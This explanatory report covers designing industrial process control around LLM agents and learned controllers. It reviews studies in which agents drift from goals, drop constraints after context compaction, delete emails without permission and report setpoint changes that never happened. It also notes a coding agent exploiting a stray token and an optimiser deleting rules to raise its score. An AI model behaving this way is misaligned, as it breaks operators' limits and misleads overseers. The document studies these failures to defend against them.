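|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | The agent respects the by-product limit for a week, then pursues only energy savings | The behaviour stops, at least for a while |
| Model drift | A prediction model still estimates 0.8% by-product at 82 °C, but an ageing catalyst has raised the true figure to 1.2% | None, until engineers retrain the model |
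| Badly specified goal | Engineers write "save cooling energy" and forget the limit, so the agent heads for 88 °C on the first day | None, until someone corrects the instruction |
| Single wrong action | The agent reads 1.7% as 0.7% and raises the setpoint once | Little, since the next review would probably read the figure correctly anyway |

Model drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs because the plant or its data have changed since training. An agent that relies on the outdated prediction breaks the limit even though it is still pursuing both parts of its goal. Software can detect some changes from the inputs alone, such as when a new supplier's feed moves them outside the range of the training data. An ageing catalyst is harder to detect because the inputs stay within that range and only the relationship between temperature and by-product changes, so somebody has to compare the predictions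 with laboratory results.

Restarting the agent is an easy diagnostic test, but an engineer should first return the setpoint to 80 °C. Otherwise the new session begins with the reactor running steadily at 88 °C, and the agent may treat that temperature as normal.

### Why a long run changes behaviour

Researchers have proposed four mechanisms, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The simplest explanation for goal drift is that early instructions lose influence as the context fills. The context is the text that the model receives at each step, which in a continuous session includes everything so far. If each review of the reactor adds 2,000 tokens, 48 reviews a day add 96,000, and a 200-token instruction shrinks to about 0.2% of the text. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that prohibitions lose the most influence.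 An agent that obeys "state the batch number in every report" keeps adding examples of the rule to its context, whereas obeying "do not raise the setpoint without a laboratory result" adds none. The study ran 4,416 trials on 12 models. Its headline result is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth, but its detailed results show exactly that fall for one prohibition in one Mistral model, while several other prohibitions stayed near 100%. The study therefore does not establish that prohibitions in general fade as the context grows, although some rules do.

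There is better evidence that summaries drop constraints. When the context is nearly full, the software around the model usually has the model summarise the work so far, then deletes the history and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. With a context window of 128,000 tokens, the reactor's agent would need compaction about once a day.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of harmless work, and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke its rule while the full history was present. After one compaction, which summarised the history, they broke it in 30% of runs. In 81 runs where other models checked the summaries, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but they broke 40% of those it had dropped. Restoring the missing rule to the summary cut one model's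 violation rate from 60% to zero, which is strong evidence that losing the rule caused the violations. However, Chen deliberately forced the summaries to be short, and violations were much rarer when the models had 300 words for the summary than when they had 15.

The type of rule also mattered. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, but by only 6 for rules that models tend to follow without being told, such as not disclosing personal data. A model might refuse to disable the reactor's trip whatever its summary contained, but it would not know from its training about a 1% by-product limit or an 82 °C limit for one feed, which exist only in the plant's documents.

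*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) found similar losses with stronger models on long programming tasks. The task had three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them and the tenth about two, because each summary was based on the previous one and nothing restored a lost rule. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, although the prompt had asked for constraints to be kept. But the cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so lost rules cannot explain how it started.

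Estimates of how many constraints survive summarisation differ widely. In 44 real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% of users' constraints. The summaries lost 6% of the statements about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured average retention of only 17%. They mostly used smaller models and inserted constraints into long, stitched-together conversations, which probably made the constraints look incidental. Designers can't assume that either rate applies to a plant, but both are too low for a safety limit.

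A third mechanism is imitation. A language model continues patterns in its context, which after 300 reviews contains 300 examples of the agent's own behaviour. If the last 20 raised the setpoint, another rise is likely. To test this mechanism, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, replaced an agent's earlier answers with meaningless text. The more of these answers the context contained, the worse the agent pursued its goal. Filling the same space with one repeated token had much less effect, which suggests that context length alone is not responsible. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

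In the last mechanism, a measurable local target displaces the stated goal. The reactor's energy meter might update every minute and the laboratory's by-product report every eight hours, so the agent gets 480 energy readings for each by-product result. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) describe something similar in simple control tasks, some of which required keeping quantities near a target. The language models often began well but later tried to maximise a single quantity, even when their context windows were far from full.

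*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a related failure in software that rewrote an agent's instructions to improve its score. A faulty label counted the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses as errors, so the software deleted the tax rules from the instructions. The score rose, but the agent became worse at its job. The case shows how an optimiser can remove a constraint that its score does not reward, although it differs from drift within a session because the software changed the agent's instructions.

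### When the reward omits the constraint

A learned controller can behave like the drifted agent from its first day. Its training maximises a reward, a number calculated at each step. For the reactor, engineers might write:

reward = −(hourly energy cost) − λ × (percentage points of by-product above 1%)

Without the second term, training favours the highest permitted temperature. The controller already targets 88 °C when it is installed at the plant, and it has no written instruction that anyone could repeat to it.

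The term works only if λ is large enough. Suppose each degree above 83 °C saves €3 an hour and adds 0.1 percentage points of by-product. With λ at €20 per percentage point, an extra degree adds a €2 penalty but saves €3, so the controller still learns to run at 88 °C. λ must be above €30 per percentage point before exceeding the limit costs more than it saves.

Engineers call this a misspecified reward. It is easier to find than goal drift because the behaviour appears in the first test, if that test measures by-product. If the simulator calculates only temperature and energy, the controller will appear to perform very well.

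### What the drift experiments measured

Arike and colleagues put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and each step represented a quarter of trading. In one test, emails and news articles pressed the agent for 30 steps to pursue profit instead. In another, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily for up to 64 steps, more than 90,000 tokens, and then return to its original goal for 10 steps. The researchers used 20 random seeds and compared each run with one where the agent had no competing goal:

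drift = share of budget invested according to the goal in the comparison run − share in the test run

If the shares were 80% and 60%, the drift was 0.2. Negative results counted as zero.

All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted in at least one setting. When the agents were under pressure and their goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. An emphatic statement, which told the agent to ignore the competing goal completely, reduced drift significantly in every case. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially even after only 16 steps with the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made purchases against its original goal in 240 runs, but it sometimes failed to sell everything it had bought earlier.

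Across the models, failing to undo old decisions was more common than making new bad ones. Similarly, the reactor's agent could be told to save power until the electricity tariff falls at 18:00 and then return to 80 °C. It might stop raising the setpoint at 18:00 but leave it at 86 °C.

Part of this no longer applies to newer models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted in 30 steps. The instructions were more explicit than in the original study, which may explain some of the improvement.

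The newer models' improvement was fragile. When they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. In the hardest version, which included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the correct portfolio within 10 steps. Most others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old holdings. In a second simulation, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered from the same kind of handover. Recovery evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

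A model that resists drift in one kind of task may not resist it in another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 12 programming tasks per run, with 10 runs in each setting. In one setting, the system prompt told the agent to save time by skipping a repeated login check, while comments in the code argued for better security. GPT-5 mini, which had resisted drift in the trading simulation, went from no violations to violating the instruction in every run by the ninth task, even though the instruction stayed in the system prompt throughout.

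The agents in that study mostly drifted towards security and privacy, values that their training had probably reinforced. At a reactor, even drift towards caution may be harmful. An agent that keeps lowering the temperature because the operators' notes mention overheating could slow the reaction until unreacted feed accumulates, and that feed can later react all at once.

### From trading simulations to a plant

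The percentages from these experiments do not apply directly to a plant. The trading agents faced two opposed goals and repeated messages favouring the wrong one. A plant agent usually balances goals that are mostly compatible, and pressure on it is more likely to come from production targets and its own energy figures. Its mistakes also change the process it has to manage next.

The runs were also short by industrial standards. With one review every half hour, 30 steps would cover 15 hours, and the longest trading runs, at 74 steps, would cover 37 hours. Joo and Kim's successful runs on a real plant took at most a little over an hour. No published experiment appears to measure an LLM agent's goal drift on a plant over several weeks.

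The mechanisms are more likely than the numbers to carry over to industrial control, because they depend on how the agent's software manages text. Compaction can delete a by-product limit as easily as a rule about email. Designers have some control over whether these mechanisms operate, because a reactor agent that starts each review without the previous conversation has no long history to compact or imitate.

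### Designing against drift

The first precaution is to restate the goal and limits at every decision. The software should read them from a protected source, such as a database that the agent cannot edit, and insert them word for word. For the reactor, the text might be: "Minimise cooling energy. Keep by-product below 1%. Maximum setpoint for this feed: 82 °C. If the latest laboratory result is more than eight hours old, do not raise the setpoint." The software has to look up the maximum setpoint each time, or it will repeat an outdated limit when the feed changes.

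Chen tested this by reinserting the rule after each compaction, which added about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero in all seven models, and the agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect users' constraints in a separate list and append it to each summary. The list retained over 90% of the constraints, and the models complied with 93% to 96% when asked to choose between two responses.

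However, restating a rule does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent was told to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted none without permission before compaction, but did so in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. When the user restated the rule, it still did so in 13 sessions. The programming agents also violated an instruction that never left their prompt. A restated limit should therefore count as help for the agent, not as a protective barrier.

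Short sessions remove more of the problem. The reactor's agent could begin each review with only its instructions, current readings, the feed limit and recent laboratory results. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90% of constraints in one set of conversations, far more than summaries of 100,000-token histories. Arike and colleagues found more drift after longer temporary phases. This evidence is indirect, because neither study tested scheduled restarts on a plant.

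Restarting the agent also erases useful information, such as an operator's warning that a sensor is unreliable. If the agent writes handover notes for its next session, the notes can pass on its drift, as GPT-4o mini's history did. It is safer for operators to enter such facts in the plant's own records and for the software to supply them to each new session. The software should also supply the normal setpoint of 80 °C, because restarting the agent leaves the reactor in its current state.

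Constraints that must hold should be enforced outside the agent, by software that compares each command with a limit and does not rely on conversation history. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, deterministic checks cut the number of scenarios ending in a plant stop from 13 to 7 with Llama 3.2 3B, while review by a language model did not help. Those scenarios tested responses to faults, not drift. Checks on single commands can miss drift because each half-degree step is acceptable on its own, so the software also needs a cumulative limit on setpoint changes.

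Finally, something other than the agent should score its actions against the original goal. A script could count the reviews in which the agent raised the setpoint while the by-product was above 1% or the laboratory result was out of date. If the count rose from 5 of 336 reviews in the first week to 40 of 336 in the third, the rate would have risen from 1.5% to 11.9%. Statistical detection methods are needed to decide when such a rise is more than chance.

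The script should use plant data and fixed rules where possible. Saebo and colleagues found simple pattern matching more reliable than a language model for recognising violations in code. Agents' self-reports should at most supplement the data and rules. Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes that had never happened, although Arike and colleagues found that agents' statements of their goals matched their measured drift. Engineers should also avoid automatically rewriting the agent's instructions to improve the score, since this could remove any constraint that the score doesn't measure.

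These experiments show that drift can be measured from actions, but not that scoring prevents it. The delay is also a problem at the reactor, where laboratory results arrive eight hours apart. An agent that raised the setpoint by half a degree at each review could raise it by 8 °C before the next result arrived.

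## Deciding what the AI component may control

The role given to an AI component is the first thing to decide, because it limits the harm the component can do before any check or backup acts. For example, an agent that can write setpoints and drifts towards saving energy could raise the reactor's temperature setpoint by 8 °C between two laboratory results. If the agent could only advise an operator, the same drift would produce a series of bad suggestions.

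The possible roles, from least to most authority, demand different things of the fallback:

| Role | Reactor example | What the fallback has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Write control code offline | Drafts the program that starts the stirrer and opens the feed, for an engineer to review | Restore the last approved program |
| Advise | Tells the operator that 78 °C would suit this feed | Nothing automatic, but operators must be able to run the plant unaided |
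| Propose setpoints for approval | Enters 78 °C and waits for the operator to accept it | Leave the setpoint alone if nobody answers |
| Write setpoints within limits | Changes the setpoint itself, between 70 and 88 °C | Return to a setpoint stored in the PLC, without the agent's help |
| Drive actuators | Computes the cooling valve's position in every scan | Switch to a conventional controller automatically, almost at once |
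| Perform a safety function | Decides when to shut the reactor down | Bring in a second, independent safety function, if there is one |

### Writing control code offline

An AI component that writes code offline never interacts directly with the running plant. Once an engineer has approved and loaded the program, the PLC runs it like any other. The difficulty is finding any mistakes before the program runs.

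In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often programs written by language models work. They wrote 100 tasks in motion control and material handling. Six models each wrote three programs per task, each in a single attempt and without tools. The researchers ran each program against simulated equipment. The program's outputs moved the simulated devices, and the devices' new positions determined the sensor readings for the next scan. Varying the conditions, for example by using a slower gripper, gave 473 cases.

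| Model | Success, all cases | Success, hard cases | Safety violations, cases that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 25% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61% | 14% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 3% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 0% | 26% |

Easy tasks involved one basic function, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of those cases. Hard tasks involved separate jobs sharing equipment. Of GPT-5.5's hard motion cases that ran, 65% broke a safety constraint, for example by moving a device when an interlock should have prevented it. About 9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's successful cases included a violation, so completing a task did not guarantee safety. The tasks were feasible, since the researchers' reference programs succeeded in all 473 cases without a violation.

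A typical error is to assume that a command has taken effect. In one example, the program commands a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the workpiece. At the reactor, the equivalent program would start the stirrer, wait ten seconds and open the feed valve without checking that the stirrer is turning. Tests in which the stirrer started promptly would not reveal the error.

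Simple acceptance checks miss these errors. Among GPT-5.5's programs with the right format and the right inputs and outputs, 37% of cases still ended in a failed task or a safety violation. Kim and colleagues also adapted four published workflows that add steps such as compilation, retrieval of examples or formal verification. Their overall success rates ranged from 53% to 63%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5 alone in a matched run. One workflow generated both a program and the properties used to verify it. The program and the properties both required the gripper to keep hold of the workpiece until a receiver was confirmed to be holding it, which could not happen until the gripper let go, so the program passed verification but waited for ever.

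Engineers should write the acceptance tests for generated code from their own knowledge of the plant, rather than use the same model to generate both the code and its tests. They should also keep generated code separate from the interlocks, because a careless download to a shared PLC can overwrite the interlock logic.

The percentages would be different at a real plant. Nobody has compared the simulated equipment with measurements from physical machines, and the tasks did not include controlling a chemical reaction. An engineer would also normally let the model revise its code after a failed test.

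### From advice to valve positions

An AI adviser needs readings from the plant but doesn't need to send anything back, so the plant can push data to it through a one-way link. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends this arrangement for AI systems generally. A wrong recommendation can then affect the reactor only if a person acts on it. If the adviser fails, operators must work without it. Their ability to do so can fade without practice, so they need regular shifts with the adviser switched off.

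Approval adds a software path from the AI to the PLC, with an operator between them. Checking each of the reactor agent's 48 daily proposals against the batch sheet would take 96 minutes a day at two minutes each, so an operator with other work may start to accept proposals unread. The agent then has, in effect, the authority to write setpoints, whatever the design documents call its role. The software can help by showing the feed's limit from the plant database next to the proposal, rather than the agent's account of that limit. Proposals should also expire after a few minutes, because the feed may change in the meantime.

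When the agent writes setpoints itself, the width of the permitted range matters more than the agent's average accuracy. Engineers should assume that it will eventually write the worst value the range allows. A range of 70 to 88 °C would let it write 84 °C for the feed with the 82 °C limit, or drift slowly to 88 °C. With a range of 78 to 82 °C, the PLC would reject both. The narrower range sacrifices little on ordinary feed, because the by-product exceeds its limit above 83 °C anyway. If another feed runs best at 87 °C, an operator can set that value by hand.

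A fixed range of allowed commands works less well for a learned controller that drives the cooling valve. Closing the valve is correct while the reactor is warming up but dangerous once the reaction is giving off heat, so the valve's position alone does not determine whether a command is safe. If the valve closed at the wrong time, the reactor would also heat up too fast for a person to take over. The plant therefore needs a backup controller that is already running and a rule for switching to it.

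### Functions to withhold in every role

Some permissions are dangerous whatever the AI's role, because they let it remove the protection against its own mistakes. An AI component should not be able to change the trip setting, bypass an interlock, silence an alarm, widen its own limits or edit the log of its commands. It also should not restart the reactor after a trip, because the condition that caused the trip may still be there and the AI may have caused it.

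An agent can use any access it finds, as the PocketOS coding agent did with a stray token, so instructions in a prompt are not enough to limit what it can do. The reactor agent's account on the control network should therefore be able to write to one setpoint and nothing else. CISA also recommends that AI systems have a distinct identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell an agent's commands from an operator's.

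An AI component can also end up with control that nobody at the plant decided to give it. Suppliers are building AI features into control devices, and some of these need an internet connection to work. CISA advises plants to require details of such features in their contracts and to specify when operators can switch them off.

### What nine government agencies recommend

The most direct official advice on roles comes from that December 2025 guidance, which CISA and Australia's ASD led. The other signatories are the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

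The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments, because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can fabricate plausible information. This rules out giving an LLM agent the last role in the table. For the other roles, they recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays.

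"Limit" is weaker than "prohibit", and the agencies do not say how much unsupervised control is acceptable. The reactor's agent, which writes setpoints without approval, is a borderline case. An operator who approves a setpoint before it takes effect can take as long as necessary, because the reactor stays at 80 °C in the meantime, whereas one who is supposed to intervene after a bad command may not have enough time.

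Another recommendation is that plants set thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance drops too low. They should also add the AI's failure states to their safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace it. At the reactor, those states would include the agent no longer responding, writing an invented setpoint, reporting a change it never made or drifting from its goal. The operators' procedure should include how to recognise each one and which switch disconnects the agent.

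The guidance is voluntary and contains no numerical criteria for this, so a designer has to supply them. Its only targets, such as a 25% reduction in downtime, are in a fictional business case about maintaining a generator. For the reactor, a first version might revert to 80 °C if the agent misses two reviews in a row, or if the PLC rejects three of the agent's commands in a day. These figures are guesses, and engineers would have to adjust them after seeing how often the rules disconnect a healthy agent.

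### What the functional safety standards require

IEC 61511, the process industries' safety standard, requires designers either to build the ordinary control system to the safety standard as well or to keep it separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. IEC 61508, the more general standard, similarly treats equipment that performs both ordinary control and safety functions as entirely safety-related, unless the designer can show that a failure in the ordinary part cannot cause a dangerous failure in the safety part.

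There is no accepted way to build an LLM agent to the safety standard, so the remaining option is to separate it from the safety system. Running the two on separate computers is not enough if the agent can affect the safety system in another way. For instance, if the agent can recalibrate the temperature sensor that triggers the trip, its software becomes part of the safety function and has to meet the standard's requirements. The same applies if the agent's server stores a password for the safety system. IEC 61508 also requires designers to identify the foreseeable dangerous failures of the ordinary control system and allow for them when specifying the safety system. These failures include wrong setpoints from the agent, which feed into the later calculation of how much each layer of protection must contribute.

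Neither standard was written with trained models in mind. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps to design safety functions. It offers an example classification with two scales. The first describes how the AI is used:

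- Level A is AI inside the safety system. In A1 it can make the system's decisions automatically, and in A2 it cannot, as when it only runs diagnostics.
- Level B is AI used only during development, with the same subdivision.
- Level C is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly.
- Level D is AI that cannot affect the safety function, because the designer has segregated it.

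The second scale describes how well engineers can assure the technology. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are sufficient. In Class II, they are not, but engineers can identify other methods that reduce the risk enough. In Class III, no such methods are known.

The reactor's agent would probably be at Level C, because a bad setpoint can make the trip act more often, and in Class III, because nobody can yet demonstrate how a large language model will behave. This is workable if the trip is independent and engineers have allowed for the extra demands on it. Moving the same model into the trip would put it at Level A1, and nobody knows how to make a Class III model safe enough for that use. The classification is useful because it separates the level, which changes with the model's access rights, from the class, which a better model might improve.

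TR 5469 contains no requirements, but a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them. According to BSI, the British standards body, the project is needed because existing functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Part 1 will set requirements for the same three situations, for use alongside the existing standards, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards body. Part 3, which contains examples of application, was still a committee draft when a voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The specification does not appear to have been published since, so a designer cannot yet claim conformity with it.

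### What European Union law requires

The two laws that matter most are the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to risk, and its Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines. Legislators changed how the two laws interact in July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Companies that supply or use AI must take measures to build their staff's understanding of it |
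| 27 July 2026 | The amendments to the AI Act enter into force and soften that duty |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the old Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products. Equivalent rules for machinery must apply by the same date |

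The high-risk duties include risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and tests of accuracy and robustness. For regulated products, they apply when the AI is the product or a safety component of it, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product.

The legal definition of a safety component in the Council of the EU's (2026) amended text is wider than an engineer might expect. It covers components with a safety function and components whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation, but under the next paragraph, any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component.

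The exclusion would probably not apply to the reactor's agent if it can write 84 °C for the feed with the 82 °C limit, because its failure could then injure someone, even though saving cooling energy sounds like performance optimisation. Capping the agent's range at 82 °C would make the exclusion easier to defend. This is an interpretation, and the European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

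The type of equipment determines which law sets the technical requirements. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, the amendments exempt machinery from the AI Act's direct technical duties for high-risk systems. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Until standards for AI exist under that regulation, manufacturers can show that they comply by using those developed for the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation already requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. Pressure equipment, which may include the reactor's vessel, stays directly under the AI Act.

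An AI system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline. An operator planning to replace the agent's language model after August 2028 should find out beforehand whether that counts as a significant change.

Disagreement over machinery nearly stopped the amendments. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt all such product sectors, arguing that they were already heavily regulated and a second set of rules would duplicate work and costs. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that machinery will lack equivalent AI-specific duties until the Commission acts, possibly until August 2028, and that voluntary standards cannot replace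 legal protection. The objection seems right about the gap, because a machine's general safety requirements apply throughout but give much less detail on training data or on monitoring a model in use.

### Should AI ever perform a safety function?

Some engineers would exclude AI from safety functions altogether. Others would admit it where a verified mechanism limits what it can do.

Proponents of excluding AI from safety functions argue first that the conventional alternative is already good. The reactor's trip compares one temperature with 100 °C. Engineers can test that logic completely and measure how often its parts fail. With a trained model, they would instead have to rely on test results from situations someone thought to include, and the model's errors may cluster in unusual conditions, which is when a safety function has to act. Proponents can also object to relying on a limiting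 mechanism. A simple, verified mechanism that can recognise every dangerous output from the AI could probably perform the safety function itself, while one that misses some would leave the AI unrestrained in exactly the cases that matter.

The argument for allowing AI in safety functions is that some hazards cannot be measured with simple sensors. EUROGIP gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. A thermometer or limit switch cannot do this in an open workspace, so banning AI could leave workers less protected.

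A limiting mechanism can also work without recognising errors, by restricting which actions the AI can take. Suppose a trained model monitors the reactor's cooling flow and temperature, and recognises a loss of cooling at 86 °C, three minutes after the loss begins. The wiring lets the model trigger a shutdown but never delay or block the ordinary trip at 100 °C. A correct detection shuts the reactor down seven minutes earlier than the ordinary trip would. A false alarm interrupts production and puts the plant through an unnecessary shutdown, which carries some risk of its own. If the model misses the fault, the reactor is no worse protected than it would be without the model.

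This one-way arrangement answers the objection for the reactor only because the conventional trip is still there. It limits the harm from false alarms but does nothing about missed hazards, so the model does not justify raising the trip setting or testing the trip less often. The person detector is a harder case. Social Europe describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. A checker could catch that error only if it detected the worker itself. Engineers would have to limit the consequences in other ways, such as lowering the forklift's speed or putting a barrier between people and vehicles, and gather strong evidence about how often the detector misses someone.

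For a plant like the reactor, exclusion is the better rule wherever a conventional measurement can detect the hazard in time, and one-way shutdown requests are a reasonable addition. Where no such measurement exists, a narrow trained model may be better than nothing. CISA does not rule this out, since its warning about safety decisions names language models, while its list of established and potential AI uses includes small predictive models in PLCs that help maintain a known safe state. An LLM agent is much less suitable for the role because it is slower than such a model, harder to test and can act on a reading it has made up.

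## Choosing a safe response to each failure

Restricting the agent's role limits the damage it can do, but the reactor's agent can still stop answering, or write 84 °C for a feed that is safe only up to 82 °C. Designers need to list such failures and then define a response to each in advance. Process engineers have two established methods for compiling the list, HAZOP and STPA, and researchers have begun to adapt STPA to AI components.

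### HAZOP: guide words and deviations

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, originated at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries in the 1960s, according to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026), which applies the method to the gates of a dam's spillway. A team with mixed expertise takes one part of the plant at a time and combines each relevant quantity with a set of guide words. Each combination suggests a deviation, and the team then looks for its causes, its consequences and the existing safeguards. The guide words work for control signals as well as for flows and pressures, so a team could apply them to the agent's setpoint command:

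- **No:** the agent sends no setpoint when the feed changes.
- **More:** the setpoint is too high for the feed.
- **Less:** the setpoint is too low.
- **Reverse:** the agent raises the setpoint when it should lower it.
- **Other than:** the agent writes a water flow into the temperature field.

"Less" is easy to dismiss because a cold reactor seems safe, but this is the deviation that lets unreacted feed accumulate.

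"More" covers both 176 °C and 84 °C, which need different safeguards. The team should therefore analyse values outside the permitted range separately from values that look normal.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses SHARD, a method derived from HAZOP for computer-based systems. Analysts apply guide words to the information flowing between components, which at the reactor includes the agent's reports to the operator. Applying the guide word "other than" to these reports prompts analysts to consider that the agent might report a setpoint change that never happened. A team looking only at pipes and valves would probably miss this failure. The paper cautions that the results depend on how creatively the analysts use the guide words. This matters for AI agents because few process engineers have seen one make up a read-back value.

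### STPA: how a control action becomes unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when no component has broken. Applied to the reactor, it has five steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The losses are injury and a damaged vessel. The hazards are contents hotter than the limit for their feed, and a build-up of unreacted feed.
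2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and which information comes back. The operator instructs the agent, the agent sends setpoints to the PLC, and the PLC moves the cooling valve. Temperatures and laboratory results return.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out why each one might happen.
5. Turn the results into requirements.

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. The context is essential. An aircraft's automatic brakes are safe on landing and dangerous during take-off, and engineers would never include a command that was dangerous in every context. The handbook gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe, which apply to the agent's setpoint write as follows:

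| How the action is unsafe | Example at the reactor | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The setpoint is 87 °C when a feed with an 82 °C limit is due, and the agent does not lower it | The PLC keeps the new feed out until the setpoint and the temperature are below its limit |
| Wrongly given | The agent writes 84 °C while the 82 °C feed is in the vessel | Software refuses any setpoint above the limit for the current feed |
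| Wrong time or order | The agent writes 87 °C for the next feed before the 82 °C feed has left | The PLC accepts the new setpoint only when the old feed has gone |
| Wrong duration | The agent lowers the setpoint to 72 °C until its next review, then stops responding, and unreacted feed builds up | Every temporary setpoint expires unless the agent renews it |

Software that checks the agent's commands cannot prevent the failure in the first row, because there is no command to check. The requirement has to go into the PLC's interlocks. The last row needs some interpretation. A setpoint stays in force until something overwrites it, so its duration matters as much as that of braking, even though a setpoint write is a single message and the handbook applies duration only to continuous actions.

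For the fourth step, *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists typical causes, including a controller's incorrect picture of the process, late or missing feedback, wrong information from outside and conflicting commands from another controller. Several could explain the 84 °C setpoint. The batch sheet might be for the wrong feed, the last laboratory result might be eight hours old, or an operator might have entered 78 °C by hand and the agent overwrote it a few minutes later. The last cause suggests a separate requirement, that a manual setpoint locks the agent out until the operator releases it.

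The remaining cause is that the model may generate 84 even if all the information is correct. This fits under flaws in decision-making in Thomas's scheme, but the remedy has to be outside the agent.

An analyst who examines setpoint writes one at a time would miss two of the failures described earlier. In goal drift, each half-degree increase can be acceptable in its context, so the analysis has to include sequences of writes. A false report appears in STPA only as misleading feedback to the operator, not as a control action, so the analyst has to treat the operator as a controller too.

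### What the methods have found in AI components

The most detailed recent application is to a learned controller. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to deliver a package through a forest. Conventional STPA examines individual control actions, which are hard to isolate inside a neural network. The researchers therefore divided the flight into phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and disturbed the drone during one of them.

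In still air, the drone got past a tree in every run. Its success rate fell to 95% in wind of 4.5 metres a second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The failures at 9 metres a second came mainly from avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. Even in still air, the drone passed closer to the tree than the required minimum of 0.25 metres, which the success rate does not reflect.

The analysis exposed a real weakness, but Senczyszyn and colleagues are generous in judging the drone safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres a second, where one flight in 20 failed. The 55% figure comes from only 20 flights, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss some loss scenarios, including rare ones, and that the causes inside the network remain largely unexplained. They have retrained the drone with more wind but have not yet published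 the results.

A reactor team could adapt the procedure by dividing a batch into warm-up, reaction and cool-down, then testing the controller in each phase with a delayed temperature reading or a slow valve. These tests would reveal sensitivity only to the disturbances the team had thought to include.

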